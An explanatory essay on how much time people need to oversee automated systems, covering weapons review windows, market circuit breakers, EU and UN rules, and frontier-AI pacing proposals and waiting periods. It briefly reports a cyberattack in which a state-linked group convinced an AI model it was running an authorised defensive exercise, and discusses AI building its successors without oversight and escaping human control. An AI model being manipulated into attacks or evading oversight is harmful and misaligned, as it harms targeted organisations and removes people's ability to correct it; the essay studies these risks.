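| Can anyone undo a mistake? | No, if the interceptor hits a friendly aircraft | Usually, if the old version is still available | No |
| How far can it spread? | To every aircraft that looks similar on radar | To every computer that installs it | To every target from the same faulty database |
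| Can people test it beforehand? | Yes against rockets, less easily among friendly aircraft | Yes, on a copy of the system | Only partly, because errors in target data may stay hidden for years |
| Suitable arrangement | The machine fires, within limits people set beforehand | The machine installs in stages while people watch | A person checks the evidence and approves |

People who let a machine fire at rockets still have important decisions to make beforehand. They can choose when to switch it on, which part of the sky it covers and which routes friendly aircraft should take. Wiener said people must do this preparation before they start a machine they can't interrupt.

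Being able to withdraw a faulty software update isn't enough, because the update can do damage before anyone withdraws it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

A company can limit such damage without having a person approve each patch. Suppose 1% of patches are faulty, a faulty patch does £1,000 of damage to each computer, and the company has 5,000 computers. Installing a patch everywhere at once then costs £50,000 on average. If a day's review cuts the faults to 0.2%, but a day's exposure carries a 1% chance of a £10 million break-in, review costs £110,000 on average, of which £100,000 comes from the delay. The company could instead install the patch on 50 computers and wait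 an hour before doing the rest, which gives people time to notice a failure while it is still small. This costs about £4,600 on average, provided that any fault shows up on the first 50.

The decision whether to attack a building may have to be quicker if someone inside is firing at troops. When nobody is in immediate danger, a delay does little harm and a mistaken attack can't be undone, so the case for waiting is very strong.

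Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a way to enforce such distinctions. A mechanism separate from the AI would hold any high-stakes action for a limited time and cancel it unless someone with authority approved. A lethal strike that risked irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval, while a system could move or collect sensor data by itself. Deceiving the AI would not let an enemy bypass the hold.

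Cancelling by default makes sense for a strike on a building but would let an incoming rocket through, so the default has to depend on which mistake is worse. The people on duty also need to know exactly what ends the hold, as Patriot's failed "second look" showed. Oktenli's proposal would slow autonomous systems down to human speed for irreversible strikes, although he says that slowing them to that speed is not the answer.

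He also warns against judging each action separately. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations in which a state-linked group had convinced an AI model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. People stepped in at only a few points. Reading a file or scanning a network may look harmless and easy to stop, but a long series of such steps can end in an irreversible theft. A useful hold therefore has to come before the series becomes dangerous, and that point is harder to identify than a missile launch.

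### Five seconds before a lethal strike

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack and the attack itself. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. ARI's analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that human judgement should be presumed unreliable when people have less time than that. Systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt. Commanders could waive the rule when an operation required it, or set longer minimums where, for example, many civilians were present.

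Waiting five seconds for a person would often do little harm. In ARI's opening scenario, a fast attack boat approaches an aircraft carrier's escorts. At 40 knots, the boat would travel about 100 metres in that time. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second would cover 1.5 kilometres, which is one reason to allow waivers.

ARI bases the lower limit on studies of drivers, which it reads as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. It acknowledges using driving because there is little research on military decisions. Even if the driving figures transfer, which is doubtful, they support seven seconds better than five.

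The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. ARI cites research on combat identification which found that people became significantly worse at telling friend from foe when position information arrived about ten seconds late. An officer who spends ten seconds studying a live display still sees current information, so the research doesn't show that ten seconds of review is too long.

ARI also points to the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds. Britain's Ministry of Defence put the time for review at about one minute. By either figure, the crew had more than five seconds and still made the wrong decision. ARI concedes its rule would not have fixed that problem, but argues a minimum could make a fix possible.

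The proposal, as ARI describes it, requires a delay of at least five seconds between a recommendation and an attack, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of attention. The reported reviews in Gaza would comply, since they took about 20 seconds a target. A system that released 1,000 recommendations together and attacked all the targets five seconds later would also comply. One reviewer would need 83 minutes to give each of those targets five seconds, and even then might only be reading a confidence score.

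A pause also gives the reviewer no new information. At Minab, a reviewer with five more seconds would have seen the same wrong database entry. A rule requiring a pause would help more if it also required the reviewer to see how old the intelligence was and to compare it with something outside the database.

The proposal would still stop designers from letting an attack instantly follow a recommendation when there is no urgent need. Commanders who want a shorter window would also have to ask for one, and if the Pentagon recorded their requests, it would learn how often speed is necessary. This is a modest gain from a five-second delay, and it depends on commanders not routinely waiving the rule.

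### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A crashing market once recovered after a pause of the same length. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Europe's debts, an asset manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

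Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new investor wanted to buy. According to WatersTechnology, the fast traders absorbed the first sales for nine minutes, sold heavily for three, and then passed contracts back and forth for a minute and a half. US regulators later found that in 14 seconds these traders had exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

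At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. This safeguard acts when pending orders would push the price beyond a set range (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but none could be filled. When trading resumed, selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The asset manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

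CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally. It disputes the asset manager's importance, saying the manager's program made less than 5% of sales in the final three and a half minutes of the fall. CME has an interest in defending both its safeguard and its customers. The pause came at the day's lowest price because a steep fall triggers it, and some recovery might have followed anyway. But CME's explanation of the rally is plausible, because for five seconds buyers' orders could build up while no trade could set off another.

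Few people could have understood the crash and chosen a response in five seconds. The pause probably worked by interrupting machines that were reacting to each other, with human judgement playing a small part at most, so its success is poor evidence that an officer can assess a target in five seconds.

It also covered only one market. At about 2.45, buyers began to disappear for individual shares, and some traded for a penny. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide circuit breakers never went off, because prices had not fallen far enough. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses. These could protect a firm but make the crash worse, because a firm that paused alone stopped buying while others went on selling.

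Within weeks, US regulators approved a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with a range of permitted prices around each share's recent average. If trading gets stuck at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The index reached the 7% limit four times in March 2020.

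These halts are long enough for people to read the news and call each other. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short when a major news event moved the market.

Longer halts can also deprive traders of information. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 funds and shares. Traders struggled to value funds that owned shares with no current price, which discouraged them from buying those funds when buyers were needed.

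### Why armies have no circuit breaker

An exchange can make every trader in its market wait, as it would in a batch auction, because every trade passes through its computers. Coordinating between exchanges is still difficult, which is why CME asked regulators for uniform pauses across all markets.

No single operator controls the automated systems of rival armies. Their governments could agree in advance to a pause, but each would need to confirm that the other's machines had stopped. A missile already in flight would also keep going, whereas an unfilled order to buy shares can wait without harming anyone.

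An army can still stop its own system. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that a targeting system should be suspended from comparable missions when there is credible evidence that it was involved in grave harm to civilians. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. He compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level.

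The law of war requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Hudson's rule would also suspend use of the software and data that might produce the next mistake. It could not have saved the school in Minab, but it might have protected other buildings with outdated entries. However, suspending a major targeting system during a war could leave troops without help they need, and an enemy might fabricate evidence to trigger a suspension. The rule's effects would depend largely on how quickly investigators could judge the evidence and how narrowly commanders defined a comparable mission.

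### Whether existing rules protect time to judge

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it sets no minimum time for that judgment. ARI complains that an officer who merely scans a recommendation and approves it could satisfy the directive, as could a system that attacks without approval. Oktenli objects that the directive states a requirement without a mechanism to enforce it.

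The directive is vague for a reason, since a review window that suited a strike on a building would be useless for defending against rockets. The 2023 version partly makes this distinction. It exempts from its special senior-level review certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against urgent attacks. The Pentagon could keep this flexibility and still require each weapons programme to state its review window. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive, which gave officials an opportunity to add such a requirement.

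The directive also has a gap, because software that suggests targets to a person may not count as an autonomous weapon, however little time the person has to decide. Hudson notes that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development or recommend attacks.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. Designers must also help those people stay alert to automation bias. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't specify how long any of this should take, but a company could hardly argue that its oversight was effective if staff had one second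 per case.

The act excludes military systems, and its high-risk list exempts software that detects financial fraud. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply to the bank whose software blocks house deposits, even if a customer lost a home as a result.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement, Article 14, doesn't yet apply to any high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus law postponed the start date for systems on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the provisions that the Commission proposed to delay. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the high-risk duties now begin in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament,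 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. It gives companies more time to build proper oversight, but the people their systems judge must wait longer for that protection.

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on possible elements of an international instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes their description of such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

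The description depends on what the combination can do, so it seems to cover a Patriot battery even when the crew has chosen semi-automatic mode. It is less clear whether it covers planning software that gives a person a list of targets. Sari thinks the wording could cover whole networks of sensors and analytical programs, and expects the ambiguity to come up again in later negotiations.

The draft that the experts discussed that week partly protected human judgement. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty praised the draft's limits on where, when and how many times a weapon may attack, and its requirement that people be able to deactivate the weapon. Such limits reduce how far a mistake can spread even when nobody can review each shot.

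An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. Under this wording, a state could choose the self-destruct mechanism and give its operators no time to intervene. The draft also called for measures against automation bias but set no minimum time for review.

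Governments disagree about the basic terms too. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's view is that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

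On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them could block a minimum time for human review.

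## Arguments for slowing deployment, and the objections

A minimum review time protects oversight once a system is running. People can also protect it by delaying deployment until the system's supervisors know how it goes wrong. Delay slows the introduction of new systems but doesn't change how fast they run, so it mainly helps the bank's analyst who gets new fraud software every week, rather than the one who gets 120 alerts an hour.

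### The argument from readiness

The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. Supervisors can reliably catch a system's errors only if they know how it tends to fail.
2. They get that knowledge from training, testing and experience.
3. All of these take calendar time.
4. The system should therefore stay out of real use until its operators are ready.

It is mostly true that supervisors need to know how a system fails, and this knowledge can make up for much of the time they lack. Suppose six of the 120 payments that the fraud software flags in an hour are legitimate, and five of those six are among the 15 house deposits on the list. An analyst with time to check 12 payments will find an average of 0.6 mistakes by choosing at random, but an average of four if they know that the software misjudges house deposits and check 12 of those.

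People who don't understand a system can also intervene when they shouldn't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop software for air combat. Expert test pilots could override the software, and often did too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. People can catch some errors without understanding the software, though, such as the wrong database entry for the school in Minab.

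In his Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, distinguishes crews trained to carry out drills from experts who can think critically about situations the drills don't cover. He says expertise takes job-focused training, suitable experience, expert mentors and, above all, time. He cites research suggesting that operators of complex weapons need several years of full-time work just to become competent.

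Good training may shorten this. In a simulator, a crew can see more false radar tracks in a week than in years of real duty. Hawley's team tried a course for Patriot crews based on deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific skills with expert feedback. He reports that it went well with soldiers from a working unit, though he was judging his own project.

Improving a system, even to make it safer, can lengthen the wait before deployment because it can leave operators less ready for a while. When the Army changed Patriot's controls after 2003, crews needed new procedures and therefore more training, which mildly surprised Hawley's team.

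The argument's weak point is its assumption that operators become ready as time passes. The Army had 19 years with Patriot before the accidents. Afterwards, units could get extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it trained people and kept moving soldiers to new jobs. Suppose an operator needs two years to become competent and leaves after three. Once the weapon has been in service for a few years, a third of its operators are competent, and that share never rises. If they leave after two years, none are competent. Critics are therefore right that waiting without better training achieves nothing, and a test of readiness would be better than a fixed delay.

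### What a readiness standard would measure

A readiness standard would allow a system into use when its operators pass a test, regardless of the schedule. Hawley argues that the Army should test equipment together with its crew and the organisation around them, because testing the hardware alone gives a biased picture. In 2011 he quoted the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, who had found that the latest version of Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Under a readiness standard, the Army would have had to improve the training or simplify that version before sending it to units.

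The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests measurements for military AI in general, including accuracy at a particular task, performance under stress, vulnerability to manipulated data, and delay when decisions are urgent. The Pentagon would take these measurements before awarding a contract and again after deployment, and would test people and AI as a team. The memo acknowledges that experts haven't agreed on how often to repeat the tests.

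The most useful figures about the operators would be how many planted errors they catch, how quickly, and how often they wrongly overrule the machine. The last figure matters because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. Testers should also assess operators at the end of a long shift, with some of the usual data missing, and have them practise shutting the system down.

Such a test takes time as well. If a team misses a fraction p of errors, its chance of catching all of n planted errors is

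(1 − p)ⁿ

A team that misses a fraction p of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all of 3/p planted errors. To be reasonably sure that a team misses fewer than one error in ten, testers have to plant about 30 and see the team catch them all. For one in 100, they need about 300. With one planted error in every half-hour of simulated work, the shorter test takes 15 hours and the longer one 150, or nearly four working weeks. A bank that replaces its software every week couldn't put one team through the longer test before the next version arrived. Several teams could share the work, but the result would describe their average. In either case, testers can plant only errors that they have thought of.

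### What waiting costs, and what only use can teach

Delaying deployment can lead to deaths, as it would with a warning system that could already be protecting soldiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about medicine, even though he wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure, and says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, delaying the most capable AI could lead to a great many deaths. Such a delay is justified only if supervisors catch more of the serious errors after it than they would have caught before.

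Another objection is that rivals won't wait, as with the two banks in the race game. But a rushed system gives its owner an advantage only if people can use it. Patriot was of little use once the Air Force stopped trusting it in 2003, and the test pilots who overrode the air-combat software too early lost any benefit from its tactics. This answer fails where a badly supervised system is still much better than none, or where the first side to act wins permanently.

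A harder objection to answer is that people learn how a system fails only by using it. Simulators leave out failures their designers didn't imagine. Ding's account of the Kabul airlift also suggests that real users can teach programmers a lot in hours. If a readiness standard required complete knowledge before any use, nothing would enter service.

### Staged deployment

Staged deployment is a middle course in which a system enters use gradually and moves to the next stage only when its supervisors are ready. A bank could first run new fraud-detection software in the background, where it scores payments but blocks none, and compare its scores with analysts' decisions. Next, the software could hold payments at one branch until an analyst approved or refused them. If that went well, the bank could let it block small payments on its own, and later extend this to larger payments and other branches.

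Suppose the software wrongly blocks one house buyer's deposit in every 1,000 payments, and complaints take six weeks to arrive. If the bank installs the software everywhere and handles 10,000 payments a day, the software will block ten deposits a day and about 420 before the bank hears of the first. If the bank instead starts with a trial at a single branch that handles 100 payments a day, the first wrongly blocked deposit would probably occur within a month. The bank would hear of it six weeks later, after about seven customers had been harmed. The trial delays the discovery by a month but spares more than 400 people.

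Small trials are bad at finding rare faults. If the software blocked only one deposit in 100,000 payments, the branch would need more than eight years to be fairly sure of seeing one. Some faults also appear only in new conditions, as Patriot's did. And a bank that has promised its investors a national launch may go ahead even if the trial is disappointing.

AI companies use stages too. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. These classifiers are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it tested it further and strengthened its monitoring.

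Internal use is not the safest stage for a model that can do AI research, though it is for most products because few people depend on the result. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful models can no longer be safely released. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but the model may still be used to develop its successor.

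### How long AI companies test before release

The clearest evidence that testing time has shrunk comes from one Financial Times report. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025), OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes had less than a week by the time of the report. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

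The number of days spent on testing is a rough measure of how well a company tests. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team a month, and a company can hire more testers. But some faults appear only after people have used a model for weeks, and adding staff doesn't shorten that time.

No comparable public figure seems to exist for 2026, so it is unclear whether testing time at OpenAI has recovered or fallen further. Anthropic's paused releases show that at least one company has since delayed a launch over a safety problem. They don't show how long testers usually get, and they are weak evidence of how Anthropic's rivals behave.

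### When AI helps to build its successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. It is a decision loop with an unusually long cycle. An AI company's people and models study how the latest model performs, decide what to change and train a new one. If the new model is better at research, the next cycle is shorter.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that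 Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

If a company trains a new model every six months and its testers need four months to learn how each one fails, the testers keep up with two months to spare. If AI then doubles the speed of research, a new model arrives every three months and the testers fall another month behind each time. After two years they have studied six of the eight models, and the newest ones, which they understand least, are doing most of the research.

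AI could speed up the testers as well. If each study then took two months instead of four, they would keep up as easily as before. Whether they keep up therefore depends largely on AI helping people understand models as much as it helps them make models more capable. Testers who rely on AI also need to know whether it shares the faults they are looking for.

Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. AI companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the far end, models would build their successors without anyone intervening or understanding the result. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

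### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems, and that the world might need to buy time. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development across the industry.

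SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, a number that later rose to 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

The signatories wanted the tools to slow down if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

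The letter attributes the lack of action to intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. That fits the race game, and the people reporting the pressure are in a position to feel it. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, added that pacing would work only internationally and that pacing done badly could make things worse. But signing a letter requires little of the signatories, many of whom run the companies whose speed worries them.

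### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea the same day. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier AI companies.

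Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model, submit it to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait would not apply to every use of the model, so researchers could use that time to study how it fails.

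Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. The proposed wait was 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety hadn't improved enough.

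Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How much time the delays would buy

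Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
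|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
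| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because it holds up one training run while other research continues. Lifland suspects the true effect is slightly larger. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but that is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

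These results are hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope, in a September essay that Gould and Bostock quote, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland thinks even two years would probably be too short, because nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, since the American lead is far shorter than the time needed.

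The date when dangerous AI arrives matters, but supervisors also need time with each model before it begins to influence the next. A 60-day wait gives them 60 days with each one. If they can learn how a model fails in 50 days, the wait helps oversight a great deal, even though it postpones superintelligence by only four months. It helps little if they need a year or if nobody knows what to look for.

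Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to slow AI development. Amodei would prefer governments to block more capable models until safeguards have improved, because this rewards companies for making safer models. Lifland would prefer them to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and expects decisions to block a model to involve disputed judgements, given the state of risk assessment. A cap avoids disputes about whether a model is safe, but it slows careful and careless companies alike.

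### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. A $5 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion, but half at one earning $10 million.

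The objection is a good reason to exempt small models, and the waiting period would already do that because it applies only to frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A wait could even help smaller rivals, since the company with the best model would lose the most by not using it. But exempting small models has a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

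Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said they should be restrained by product liability instead of a system of approvals. If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, the race would lose much of its appeal, as it did for the two banks. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and compensation comes after the harm. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this but calls Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate".

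Companies that try to slow down together may break competition law. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also cite the July staff letter as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

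The plaintiffs complain that rivals took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. Public support for the same essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared timetable would be, but the legal risk could still discourage companies from discussing a timetable. In the essay, Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that they didn't need to wait for one.

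A law would avoid both problems, because it would bind every company without requiring them to make a deal. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. At the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### What a pause would have to be used for

Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for the model to get into systems it shouldn't reach, but it doesn't help reviewers learn which of the model's mistakes are easy to miss. Better monitoring could, if it shows people what the model gets wrong and they have time to study the results.

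A pause would improve oversight only if the company used much of it to prepare the people who will supervise the model. These supervisors could work with the model on realistic tasks where mistakes do no harm, and record how it fails. Testers could then plant similar errors and measure how many the supervisors catch, with and without help from other AI models. The company would also need to rehearse stopping the model partway through a job. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now work inside Anthropic could check the results, if they were free to report bad ones.

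Fourteen days is long enough to estimate how often supervisors miss some kinds of error. One team working 80 hours could face 160 planted errors, one every half-hour. If it caught them all, it would probably miss fewer than 2% of similar errors. Two weeks is too short to discover a fault that appears only after months of use, so the same supervisors should also be tracking the previous model and passing on what they learn.

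The company should also decide before the pause what result would end it, because after six weeks of lost business almost any progress may look sufficient. If the supervisors fail, the company could extend the pause, give the model a narrower job or leave it out of research.

Some models may remain too hard to understand however long people study them. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in November that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. A readiness standard would permanently keep out of use any model that its supervisors could never learn to judge.
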